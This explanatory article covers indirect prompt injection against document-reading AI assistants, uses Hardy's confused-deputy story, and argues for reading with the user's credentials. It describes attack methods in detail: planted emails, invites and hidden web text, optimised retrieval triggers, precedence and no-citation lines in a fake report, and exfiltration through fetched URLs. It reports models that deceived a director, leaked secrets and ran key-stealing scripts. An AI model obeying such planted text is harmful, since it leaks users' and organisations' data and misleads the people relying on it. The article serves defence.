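# Prompt injection through documents an LLM reads for a user, and why the reads need the user's credentials

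## What an LLM does when it reads documents for a user

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that passes documents to a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text in reply. An attacker writes instructions into a file, an email or a web page. When the software later fetches that text and gives it to the model, the model follows the instructions as if the user or the developer had given them. The instructions may direct the software to reveal other documents. It can reveal any document it can open, so opening documents with the user's own rights, rather than through an account that can open everything, limits it to what that user may see.

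Prompt injection threatens assistants, which are products in which an LLM answers a user's requests using documents it fetches. Companies use assistants to search their files, and mail programs use them to summarise an inbox. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as the usual bait for people.

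### One question, from Ann to the answer

Suppose a company's assistant answers questions using the company's files and each employee's mail. Ann, who asks the questions, works in purchasing and can open supplier contracts. Her colleague Bob works in personnel and cannot open those contracts, but he can open salary files that Ann cannot. Carl works for an outside supplier. He cannot open any of the company's documents, but he can email Ann.

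Suppose Ann asks an LLM when the contract with Carl's firm runs out. On its own, the LLM can't answer, because it can draw only on its training text, which didn't include the contract. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk on the LLM products that he and his colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA had tested, Harang (2024) lists this limit as the first reason developers attach other software to a model. One of the most common attachments he found was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection and adds the results to the LLM's prompt (the whole text the model receives) before it answers.

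Before Ann types anything, an indexing program copies the documents, usually splits them into passages, and runs each passage through an embedding model. The model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The passages and their vectors make up the index.

When Ann asks a question, the assistant follows two steps in an order that its programmers fixed in advance. It first turns the question into a vector and finds the passages whose vectors are closest, often measured by the cosine of the angle between them. It then combines the developer's standing instructions, these passages and the question into one prompt, and the LLM generates the answer from it.

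The lookup ranks passages by how well they match the question. The ranking doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or who may read it, unless the developer adds a check. If Carl emailed Ann last week about renewing the contract, his email may match her question as closely as the contract does, and then both go into the prompt.

Many assistants now do more than two passes. In what Harang calls dynamic orchestration, the LLM's output selects a tool, such as a search or a request to another service, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The cycle repeats until the model's output ends it. This makes an assistant much more useful, but it also lets a document from the first round influence what the assistant opens in the second. Harang defines an attacker as "anyone who can get their content into an LLM prompt". By that definition, Carl is a potential attacker once the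 search picks up his email, whatever his intentions.

### Instructions and documents in one stream

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The developer's instructions, Carl's email and Ann's question all enter through the same input. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a paper on the templates that developers use to assemble prompts, calls the result "one flat token stream". The model has to infer which parts of the stream carry authority.

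Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language of the database. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name, a visitor can type a command instead, and the database may run it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the name separately and the database engine never executes the name. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that LLMs allow no such fix. Unlike a database engine, which processes instructions and data differently, an LLM only predicts the next token, so it has no separate channel for the data.

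Developers train chat models with role markers, special tokens that show where the developer's text, the user's message or a tool's output begins. They also train the models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's output. In an assistant, Carl's email would typically arrive as tool output, so its influence depends on how much that label affects the model's behavior.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data, and a dataset to test it with. None of the models tested achieved high separation. Careful prompt wording and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, and the result doesn't show how well today's models separate the two. More recent work has looked inside models for the reason separation is poor.

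Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role marker surrounded a piece of text. They used identical text under every marker so that the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. The classifiers still scored the messages as user text in four open models, with an average probability of 76 to 88 percent. Text that sounded like a user's request had much the same internal effect as text labelled as the user's.

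Markers do strongly influence the models in one study, *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examined attackers who imitate the markers by typing the same characters into a document. The software that runs the model can convert those characters into the genuine marker token or into ordinary text. In three of four model families, converting them into ordinary text lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. In the fourth, the drop was only 8 points, because the model still recognised the forged turn from its wording. Preventing outsiders from producing genuine markers is therefore well worth the trouble, but Carl can still influence a model through the wording of his email.

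Labels and warnings can make an attack fail more often, but they are not a permission check. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is direct when the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction, and indirect when someone else has placed it in content the model reads. A planted document is a file, email, ticket, invitation or page in which an attacker has placed such an instruction.

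The direct form of prompt injection became widely known first. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments in which he told GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an order to drop the task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. (A Twitter user had used the same phrase that May.) Willison pointed out that developers were already building products that combined customers' text with the developers' own instructions. He hoped for a version of the parameterised query that would keep instructions and data in separate slots. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying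 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of LLMs.

A few days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Twitter users soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. This embarrassed the startup, but the people who typed the prompts also received the replies, and no third party's documents were involved.

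*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker needs no access to the assistant, only to something it will read. One test used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. The researchers put instructions in a part of a web page that the browser does not display. When the user asked about the weather, the assistant answered, then began getting the user to reveal their name and occupation and offered a link with the name encoded in it. Another test used a mock email program built on GPT-4, with access to an inbox and an address book. A planted email made the program send its instructions on to the user's contacts. The researchers also hid instructions in code comments to test GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code. This worked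 in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

These demonstrations did not report success rates. The mock programs ran on prepared content, and the Bing Chat pages were on the researchers' own machines. They showed that the attack was possible, and the same mechanism has since appeared in real products. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a case, since fixed, in which an attacker planted instructions in a calendar invitation and the user triggered them by asking an ordinary question about her schedule.

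Some people plant instructions in documents for reasons other than stealing secrets. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve it. The recruiter gets a bad ranking, but no files leak. Access rights don't affect this kind of harm, since the recruiter was entitled to read the CV. Those rights matter when the instruction leads the assistant to open something else.

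### Who may open what

A document store controls access to each document with an access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups allowed to open it. When Ann opens a contract herself, the store checks whether the contract's ACL includes her or a group she belongs to. The ACL on a salary file includes Bob's group but not Ann or any of her groups, so the store denies her access.

When Ann uses an assistant, a program makes the request for her. It may use a service account, an identity that belongs to the application and not to any person. Service accounts often have broad read rights because a program that indexes the whole company's documents has to be able to open them. But if the assistant also uses that account to answer Ann's questions, the store checks whether the service account, rather than Ann, is on the salary file's list, finds that it is, and hands over the file.

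Attackers can also target such accounts directly. The Hacker News reports that researchers at the security company XM Cyber found ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over highly privileged service identities in Google's cloud platform for AI. The attacker could then, among other things, read every chat session. Google said the services were working as intended.

A program usually presents an access token to show the store on whose behalf it is making a request. The token is a signed, short-lived credential that identifies the requester, the service and the permissions. After Ann signs in, an identity service can issue a token in her name. The store checks the signature and expiry time, then looks for Ann on the ACL. The short lifetime limits the damage if somebody steals the token. Service accounts use tokens too, so an assistant that uses tokens is acting as Ann only if they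 are in her name.

### Hardy's compiler

Programs with more authority than their users caused trouble long before LLMs. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory named SYSX. The engineers gave it a licence to write to files in that directory so that it could record which language features people used in a statistics file there. The company's billing file was also in SYSX. One customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence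 and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then looks for the fault, and every obvious repair fails. The compiler cannot reject files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to name them. It cannot reject every file in SYSX either, because someone with proper access might want output there. A rule against the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed and need an update with each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence.

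He explains that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but no way to state which it was using for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, retells the story with an access control list (ACL) on the billing file that includes the compiler but not ordinary users. The check works as designed, but it allows the attack because it tests the compiler's right to write the file, not the customer's.

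An assistant can repeat the story in two ways, depending on who supplies the request.

| Hardy's story | Ann asks for a file she may not open | Carl's email asks for a file |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant | The assistant |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The service account's read rights | The service account's read rights, or Ann's own |
| The customer who names the file | Ann | Carl, through the text of his email |
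| The billing file | A salary file open to Bob's group | Any document that the assistant can open and Carl cannot |

Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and open a file on the customer's authority alone, so that a request for the billing file would fail. (Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that carry the permission together with the name.) Switching hats would also stop Ann's request for the salary file, because the assistant would make the request as Ann and the store would deny it. It would protect less against Carl, who may not open any files himself. He could no longer reach the salary files through Ann's assistant, but he could still reach the supplier contracts, which Ann may open.

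Hardy's compiler received the file name in a fixed place, from a known customer, so the engineers could tie the customer's authority to it. In an assistant's prompt, the request for a file may come from Ann's sentence or from the middle of Carl's email, and it helps the attacker that engineers cannot reliably tell which from the model's output. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only make attacks on an LLM less likely and less damaging, so an LLM may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

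## How a planted document makes an assistant leak, and how much it can reach

Suppose Carl is hostile and wants to use an email to get the company's documents. Five steps have to succeed. He has to place the email where the assistant searches, the search has to retrieve it when Ann asks a question, and the LLM has to obey the instruction in it. The assistant then has to gather the documents Carl wants and deliver their contents to someone who isn't allowed to open them. If any step fails, nothing leaks. Most experiments test some of these steps and assume the rest, so a success rate means little unless you know which steps it covers.

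### Placing the document

Planting a document is usually easy because an assistant is more useful when it can read other people's text. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* lists broad write access to the RAG data store, the collection that the assistant searches, among the serious faults the team commonly finds when it attacks AI systems before release to look for weaknesses. In its example, the assistant searches a user's email, so anyone who knows this and has her address can get text into the search results by sending her a message.

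A permissions review can easily miss this. The ACL on Ann's mailbox may correctly name only Ann, since only she can read the mail. But the ACL covers only reading, and almost anyone can add a message by emailing her.

The team also warns that an attacker can aim such a text very narrowly, which makes it hard to detect. An email about one supplier's renewal date will come up for few questions other than Ann's, so few people will have a chance to notice anything odd. The team often finds this fault early in a longer attack, which may end with spoiled answers on one topic or the theft of the user's documents.

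Attackers can plant instructions in documents other than emails. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the examples of product reviews and support tickets, which outsiders submit through legitimate channels and which end up in a company's knowledge base. A planted ticket in a shared collection can affect every user whose question retrieves it, while an email affects only the person who received it. A filter that checks what users type won't catch either of them.

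These routes are hard to close. A summary of the day's mail has to include mail from outside, and NVIDIA's team concedes that restricting write access often damages the feature people wanted. It suggests leaving out external email or searching it as a separate source. Users could also choose whether to search only their own documents, those from inside the organisation, or everything. For subjects such as personnel rules, a company can tightly control a small set of authoritative documents. These measures reduce the number of people who could plant a document, but colleagues who can share files still could.

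### Getting it retrieved

Ann's mailbox may hold thousands of messages, but the assistant puts only a handful into the prompt, so a planted email may not be among them. Many earlier experiments avoided this difficulty by putting the instruction in the latest email and having the user ask about that email, or by searching a collection that contained only the planted text. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested retrieval itself in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

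They divide the planted text into two parts. The attack fragment holds the instruction. The trigger fragment is a short string of tokens in front of it, and its only purpose is to make the text rank highly for a particular question. Let q be the question, D the attack fragment, x the trigger and E the embedding model. The search then gives the planted text the score

f(x) = cos( E(q), E(x followed by D) ),

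the cosine similarity between the question's vector and the vector of the whole planted text. If the search returns five results, the planted text gets in when f(x) is higher than the score of the fifth-best legitimate document. The attacker can't read the collection and so doesn't know that score. All he can do is make f(x) as large as possible.

Chang and colleagues do this with an older technique called the cross-entropy method, a form of guided guessing. Their program draws 5,000 random strings of ten tokens, puts each in front of the attack fragment and gets the resulting vector from the embedding model. It keeps the best-scoring fifth and makes each token in those strings more likely to be drawn at the same position in the next round. After 30 rounds it outputs the best string. That takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 per question at OpenAI's prices.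 The attacker doesn't need access to the company's files, but does need a fair guess at what the user will ask.

They tried this on 11 public search benchmarks, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per benchmark, they added a single planted text and checked whether it ranked among the top five results. Without a trigger, it never did on any benchmark. Copying the question in front of the attack fragment helped somewhat, but on ArguAna the text still reached the top five only about 20 percent of the time. With an optimised trigger of five to ten tokens, retrieval was nearly perfect on seven benchmarks. On harder ones, such as ArguAna and MS MARCO, about 15 tokens typically brought the retrieval rate above 80 percent.

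The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, but how well the legitimate documents matched the question did. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best legitimate document had a similarity to the question of about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A question is therefore harder to hijack when many of Ann's emails answer it well than when none of them quite does.

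The zero for text without a trigger came from an attack fragment that ordered the model to answer "Yes" to everything. The fragment contained nothing about the subject of any question, so it had little chance of ranking highly. Carl would write about the contract, so his text should rank better. The researchers' test on email suggests how much this helps. They used real messages from the collapsed energy company Enron, planted one email for each of ten common questions, and gave the assistant tools to search the mail and act on it. In four of the five attacks, copying the question into the planted email put it in the top five every time. In the fifth, it did so 56 percent of the time when the assistant's LLM was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That assistant often reworded the question before searching, which made a copied question a poorer match. The optimised trigger put the email in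 the top five every time.

An attacker also needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the company uses. A trigger built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models reached the top five results in only 10 percent of cases when the search used OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues did not test two common refinements, hybrid search (which combines vectors with keyword matching) and reranking (in which another model re-sorts the results). Either might make retrieval harder for the attacker, but a company would need to test that before relying on it.

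### Getting it obeyed

For the attack to work, the LLM must follow the instructions in Carl's email once the email is in the prompt. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this step on Copilot for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's commercial assistant for office documents (not GitHub Copilot). The assistant drew on files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. The attacker is an employee who can save a document and share it with colleagues but has no special rights over anyone else's files.

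In their main scenario, a sales manager has written a report showing that jacket sales rose. A saleswoman wants the sales director to believe that sales fell, so she shares a fake report with false figures. The fake report alone failed to deceive him because, when the director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with links, so the conflict was obvious.

The researchers then added a sentence to the fake report claiming that it took precedence over all other documents. Copilot answered from the fake alone and didn't mention the genuine report. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle and end of the document. When the researchers added a request that nobody cite the document, on privacy grounds, Copilot also left out the link, so the director couldn't trace the claim to its author. When they also marked the content as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, so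 the director couldn't get the genuine figures through Copilot either.

This is good evidence that Copilot followed the added sentences, because only they changed while the false figures stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of how often the attack works, since RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long Copilot's answers took to change and did not report a success rate. With 100 genuine documents on the topic and one planted document, the change took 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and five planted, it took 336 seconds, and when the attacker could open only half of the genuine documents, it took 587 seconds. So she could suppress documents she had no right to read. The experiments are from 2024, and Copilot may behave differently now. They also did not test the last step of a theft, which is sending the data to an outsider.

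*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured how often prompt injection succeeds against LLMs that write compliance documents from industrial source material. Instructions planted in a source document succeeded 57.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 73.2 percent for instructions appended to the prompt. For instructions meant to extract data, the rates were 58 and 72 percent.

Results varied widely around that average. In the Enron test, the planted email with the trigger and copied question was in the top five in at least 98 percent of cases, so almost all the variation came from the model's response to it. GPT-4o sent a phishing link to everyone in the user's contact list in 98 percent of runs and gave a false answer of the attacker's choosing in 16 percent. It ran a script that stole the user's SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers, in only 2 percent.

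That last figure rose to 80 percent when Chang and colleagues repeated the key theft with the same model in a system that divides the work among several agents, each an LLM with its own task and tools. They suggest that the agent that runs code received the script from another agent, without the planted email or the user's question, and so had little reason to refuse. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show how a larger system built with it will respond to the same attack.

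Low success rates also give less protection than they seem to, because an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one email will probably ignore a similar one, so the real chance would be lower, though still well above 2 percent.

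### Gathering other documents and delivering them

The saleswoman only wanted to mislead her director, so it was enough for the assistant to obey her planted instructions. Carl wants documents, and which ones he can get depends on how the assistant searches.

If the LLM searches only once, the planted email can expose only what the same search returned, such as the contract Ann asked about. If the LLM can start new searches, the email can also make it look for salary files. *SoK* (2026), a survey of assistants that search repeatedly, points out that every extra search is another chance to pick up planted text.

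Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested an attack that both gathers private data and sends it out. They built an assistant that could search an internal knowledge base and fetch web pages, and stored a secret about a fictional project in the knowledge base. A user then asked the assistant to summarize a blog post. The post contained instructions in white text on a white background, which people can't see but the assistant's software extracts with the rest of the page. The instructions told the model to look up the secret, add it to a web address on the researchers' server and fetch that address. The assistant fetched the address with the same tool it had used to read the post, and the server recorded the request, including the secret.

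Rall and colleagues produced many versions of the instruction, some reworded, some translated into Hindi and some encoded, and ran each version once on each model. xAI's Grok 4 sent out the secret in 72.4 percent of runs. The next highest rate was 29.1 percent, most models were below 10 percent, and GPT-5 nano never sent it. Model size did not predict the rate. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters leaked the secret in 28.3 percent of runs, and a DeepSeek model with 685 billion did so in only 1.9 percent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also sent the assistant straight to the hostile page and used no defence beyond the model's own training, so the rates don't measure retrieval or the performance of a well-defended product. A model that scored zero against this fixed set of known tricks might still fail against a new one.

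Commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, have had the same weakness. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) reported that the Copilot flaw allowed the first known attack on an AI agent that needed no click from the user.

### How many documents can leak

Success rates describe how likely a leak is. Its maximum size depends on the access rights, so anyone who knows those rights can work it out in advance.

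For any person or account x, let A(x) be the set of documents that x may open. Let Q be the set of documents that the assistant retrieves while it handles a request, over all its searches. A recipient is anyone who can see what the assistant outputs, including people who didn't ask the question. The leak to a recipient r is then

L(r) = Q − A(r),

which means every document in Q except those that r may open anyway.

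The formula counts every document the assistant retrieves, even if the answer doesn't quote it. This overcounts in many cases, but it is better to count too many when setting a limit, because any text in the prompt can influence the output and nobody can reliably tell from an answer which documents shaped it.

Nobody knows Q before the request, because it depends on the question and on whatever a planted document adds. But if the assistant reads with the rights of an account c, Q can contain only documents in A(c). The most that can leak to r is therefore A(c) − A(r), the documents that c may open but r may not.

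Suppose the company has indexed 10,000 documents. Ann may open 1,200 of them, and Carl may open none. If the assistant reads with a service account that can open everything, it can show Ann the 8,800 documents she may not open. Carl can receive all 10,000 if there is an outbound channel, meaning any route by which the assistant's text can reach an outsider, such as the web request in the test by Rall and colleagues. If the assistant reads with Ann's rights instead, it can't show her any documents she may not open, and Carl can receive only the 1,200 that she may open.

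| Rights used for the reads | Most that can leak to Ann | Most that can leak to Bob | Most that can leak to Carl, given an outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | 8,800 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Ann's | 0 | 900 | 1,200 |

Bob's 900 in the lower row is what remains of Ann's 1,200 documents after subtracting the 300 that he may open himself. (That he may also open 900 documents in total is a coincidence.)

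These figures are upper limits. An assistant that searches once and retrieves five passages can expose at most five documents, and an attacker would need many searches to get anywhere near 10,000. The figures also don't measure damage. Carl probably wants the supplier contracts, which Ann is allowed to open, and he may not care much about the 8,800 documents that her credentials keep from him. Using the user's credentials lowers the limit by 88 percent when Ann is the user, but would lower it by 5 percent for a finance director who can open 9,500 documents.

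The calculation also assumes the access rights are correct. If someone shared the salary folder with the whole company by mistake, the salary files are in A(Ann), so Ann reading them doesn't count as a leak. The calculation measures only disclosure, so it misses wrong answers. The sales director in *ConfusedPilot* was entitled to open both reports, so the leak to him was zero, but he still got the wrong figures.

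### To the user, to another recipient, to an outsider

The leak to the user can happen without a planted document. If the assistant reads with a service account, Ann can ask it what Bob earns. Even if she doesn't mean to pry, a question about next year's staffing budget could retrieve his salary file. NVIDIA's team commonly finds such faults, often because the program that copied the documents into the index used a token with overly broad read rights.

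A user who does mean to pry can do so systematically. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), in all existing attacks that extract documents from RAG systems, the attacker registers as a user and sends queries. Most of these queries are direct prompt injections that combine an anchor, which steers the search towards a topic such as diabetes, with a command to repeat whatever the search retrieved.

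*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of anchors. It takes a passage it has already extracted and changes some of the tokens until the new text's vector is far from the vectors of the original passage and the other queries made from it. It sends the altered text as the next query, which tends to retrieve new passages. The attack requires no knowledge of the embedding model, the LLM or the size of the collection. Within a fixed number of queries, it recovered up to 96.9 percent of a knowledge base. Against systems that screened both queries and answers, it recovered between 50.7 and 96.3 percent on the targets where it was the best-performing attack.

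So a patient employee with a program like this could get a large part of the 8,800 documents in the example. Having the assistant read with her credentials would stop this leak completely, because the program could then extract at most the 1,200 documents she could already open herself.

The user's credentials don't stop a leak to another recipient. Suppose Ann asks about a contract in a group chat that Bob also reads. The assistant retrieves the contract with her rights and posts the answer, so Bob learns something from a document he isn't allowed to open. This can happen by accident, but Bob can also cause it deliberately. He can share a document with Ann that contains instructions for her assistant to save a summary of her contracts in a folder they both use. The store will allow every read because Ann is allowed to open all of those files. Preventing these leaks requires checking the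 rights of everyone who will see the answer or summary.

A leak to an outsider needs an outbound channel and usually a planted document that makes the assistant use it, though Ann could also forward an answer to Carl by mistake. Her credentials limit Carl to the 1,200 documents she can read, and closing the channel keeps him from getting any of them. If an assistant "respects user permissions" as promised, it won't show users documents they aren't allowed to read, and any other leak is limited to documents the user can read. A company buying the assistant should still ask what happens to those documents.

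### What to ask about an assistant

- Who can write text that the assistant may retrieve? Count everyone who can email a user, send an invitation, file a ticket, post a review or share a file into a folder that the assistant searches. Note which of these routes are open to people outside the company.
- Whose rights does each read use? Ask about the search and about every tool separately, because an assistant may search the index as Ann and then open attachments with a service account. Include tools that run code. The SSH keys in the Enron test were not in the mailbox; the script took them from the computer's disk. For each account, estimate how many documents and other files it can open.
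- Who receives the output? List the user, the other members of a chat, everyone who can open a file that the assistant saves, and every outside server that the assistant or the user's browser may contact while producing or displaying an answer. For each recipient, subtract what that recipient may open from what the assistant can open. Whatever remains can leak to them.

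## Choosing what limits a read: the model, a filter or access rights

Ann isn't allowed to open the salary files, so something has to stop the assistant from showing her their contents. A developer can rely on the LLM's instructions and training, on a filter that screens questions and answers, or on the access rights of the account that reads the documents. Instructions, training and filters only make a leak less likely, while the account's rights limit how much can leak.

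### Instructing and training the model

The easiest measure is to add a few sentences to the developer's instructions telling the LLM not to reveal salaries or obey text it finds in documents. One refinement by researchers, spotlighting, uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the retrieved documents, so that the request comes last instead of Carl's email.

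Both did well in tests that used a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested them and ten other published defences against attackers who adapt to each defence. One of the paper's attack programs has an LLM write variants of the planted text, tries each on the defended system, scores the results, and starts the next round from the best variants. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for assistants with tools, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time against the two defences, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against each.

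Training on a fixed set of attacks held up no better. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, but adapted attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selection of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time.

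A company can use these percentages to judge whether it can count on a defence, but not to predict how many of Carl's emails would work, because the researchers had ample computing power and could see how each attempt turned out. Carl can't see what happens inside the company after he sends an email. If the assistant is a commercial product, though, he can buy it and practise on it.

Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training against attacks helped only if the attacks kept improving during training. OpenAI has since trained its models this way. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the company trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defender earns one for resisting and still finishing its task. An early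 version of GPT-Red found a method that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. Against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the same method works less than 10 percent of the time, and GPT-Red's direct injections overall succeed in only 0.05 percent of attempts.

Carl's injection would be indirect, and the results for indirect injection are worse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77 percent against Sol for instructions hidden in content that the model processes, about 75 times the direct rate. The two tests differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads mail.

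Anthropic published its own figures in July 2026, in the system card (the test report a developer issues with a model) for Claude Opus 5. It used 1,130 attacks from a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. If the 15 attempts had been independent, the figure for Sol would have been about 38 percent instead of 20.0, so repeated attempts do resemble one another, but they still raise an attacker's chance of success.

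It helps more when the attacker gets more attempts. In a separate test on coding tasks, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56 percent of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Rankings of models depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 comes in three variants, and both companies measured all three:

| GPT-5.6 variant | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts (Anthropic's test) | Average success of indirect attacks (OpenAI's test, from TechRepublic) |
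|---|---|---|
| Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Luna is the weakest variant in one column and the strongest in the other. The ranking of Anthropic's models also changes between tests. Claude Mythos 5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan attacks, but when the models operated a web browser without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7 percent of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent against Sonnet 5. VentureBeat found that results for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, also varied by environment. No attack worked in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but on a graphical interface the breach rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an assistant that uses other tools or reads other kinds of content.

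The best models' attack success rates have still fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in 2025 that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt and 33.6 percent within ten, which was better than its competitors at the time. The benchmark has since changed, so comparing these figures with newer ones clearly shows the direction of the change but not its exact size.

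The gap between models has stayed wide. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports later results from Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies that refuse to send confidential files to an outside provider have to choose an open-weight model, such as Nemotron, that they can run on their own machines.

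No developer has demonstrated a model that resists every prompt injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in an earlier Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan is a security company with a commercial interest in such findings, but the paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

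All of these rates concern attacks. If an honest question from Ann happens to retrieve a salary file, the model's resistance to planted instructions doesn't protect the file, because no one has planted any. To protect the salary files by instruction alone, the developer would need the LLM to work out whether each user may see each passage.

### Screening questions and answers with a model

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) puts that decision in a separate filter. An LLM first compares the user's question with written descriptions of the roles in the organisation. If the question doesn't suit the user's role, the system refuses. Otherwise it adds the role to the search query, which makes suitable documents more likely to come up but doesn't exclude the rest. The LLM then writes an answer, another program checks it against the retrieved text, and the filter checks it against the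 user's role.

Companies don't publish confidential files for experiments, so the researchers used *Dungeons & Dragons*, a role-playing game in which each class of character may cast only certain spells. They loaded 603 spell descriptions and wrote 389 questions. The system was supposed to block 261 of the questions, such as a wizard's question about a healing spell, and allow the other 128.

With the best of four LLMs, ARBITER reached 85 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 89 percent. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the system handled correctly. F1 combines precision P, the share of blocked questions that deserved it, with recall R, the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked:

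F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here precision was 0.87 and recall was 0.91, taking "block" as the positive result, which is the only reading that fits the 85 percent. At that recall, about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions got through, or one in eleven. At that precision, the system also blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted questions.

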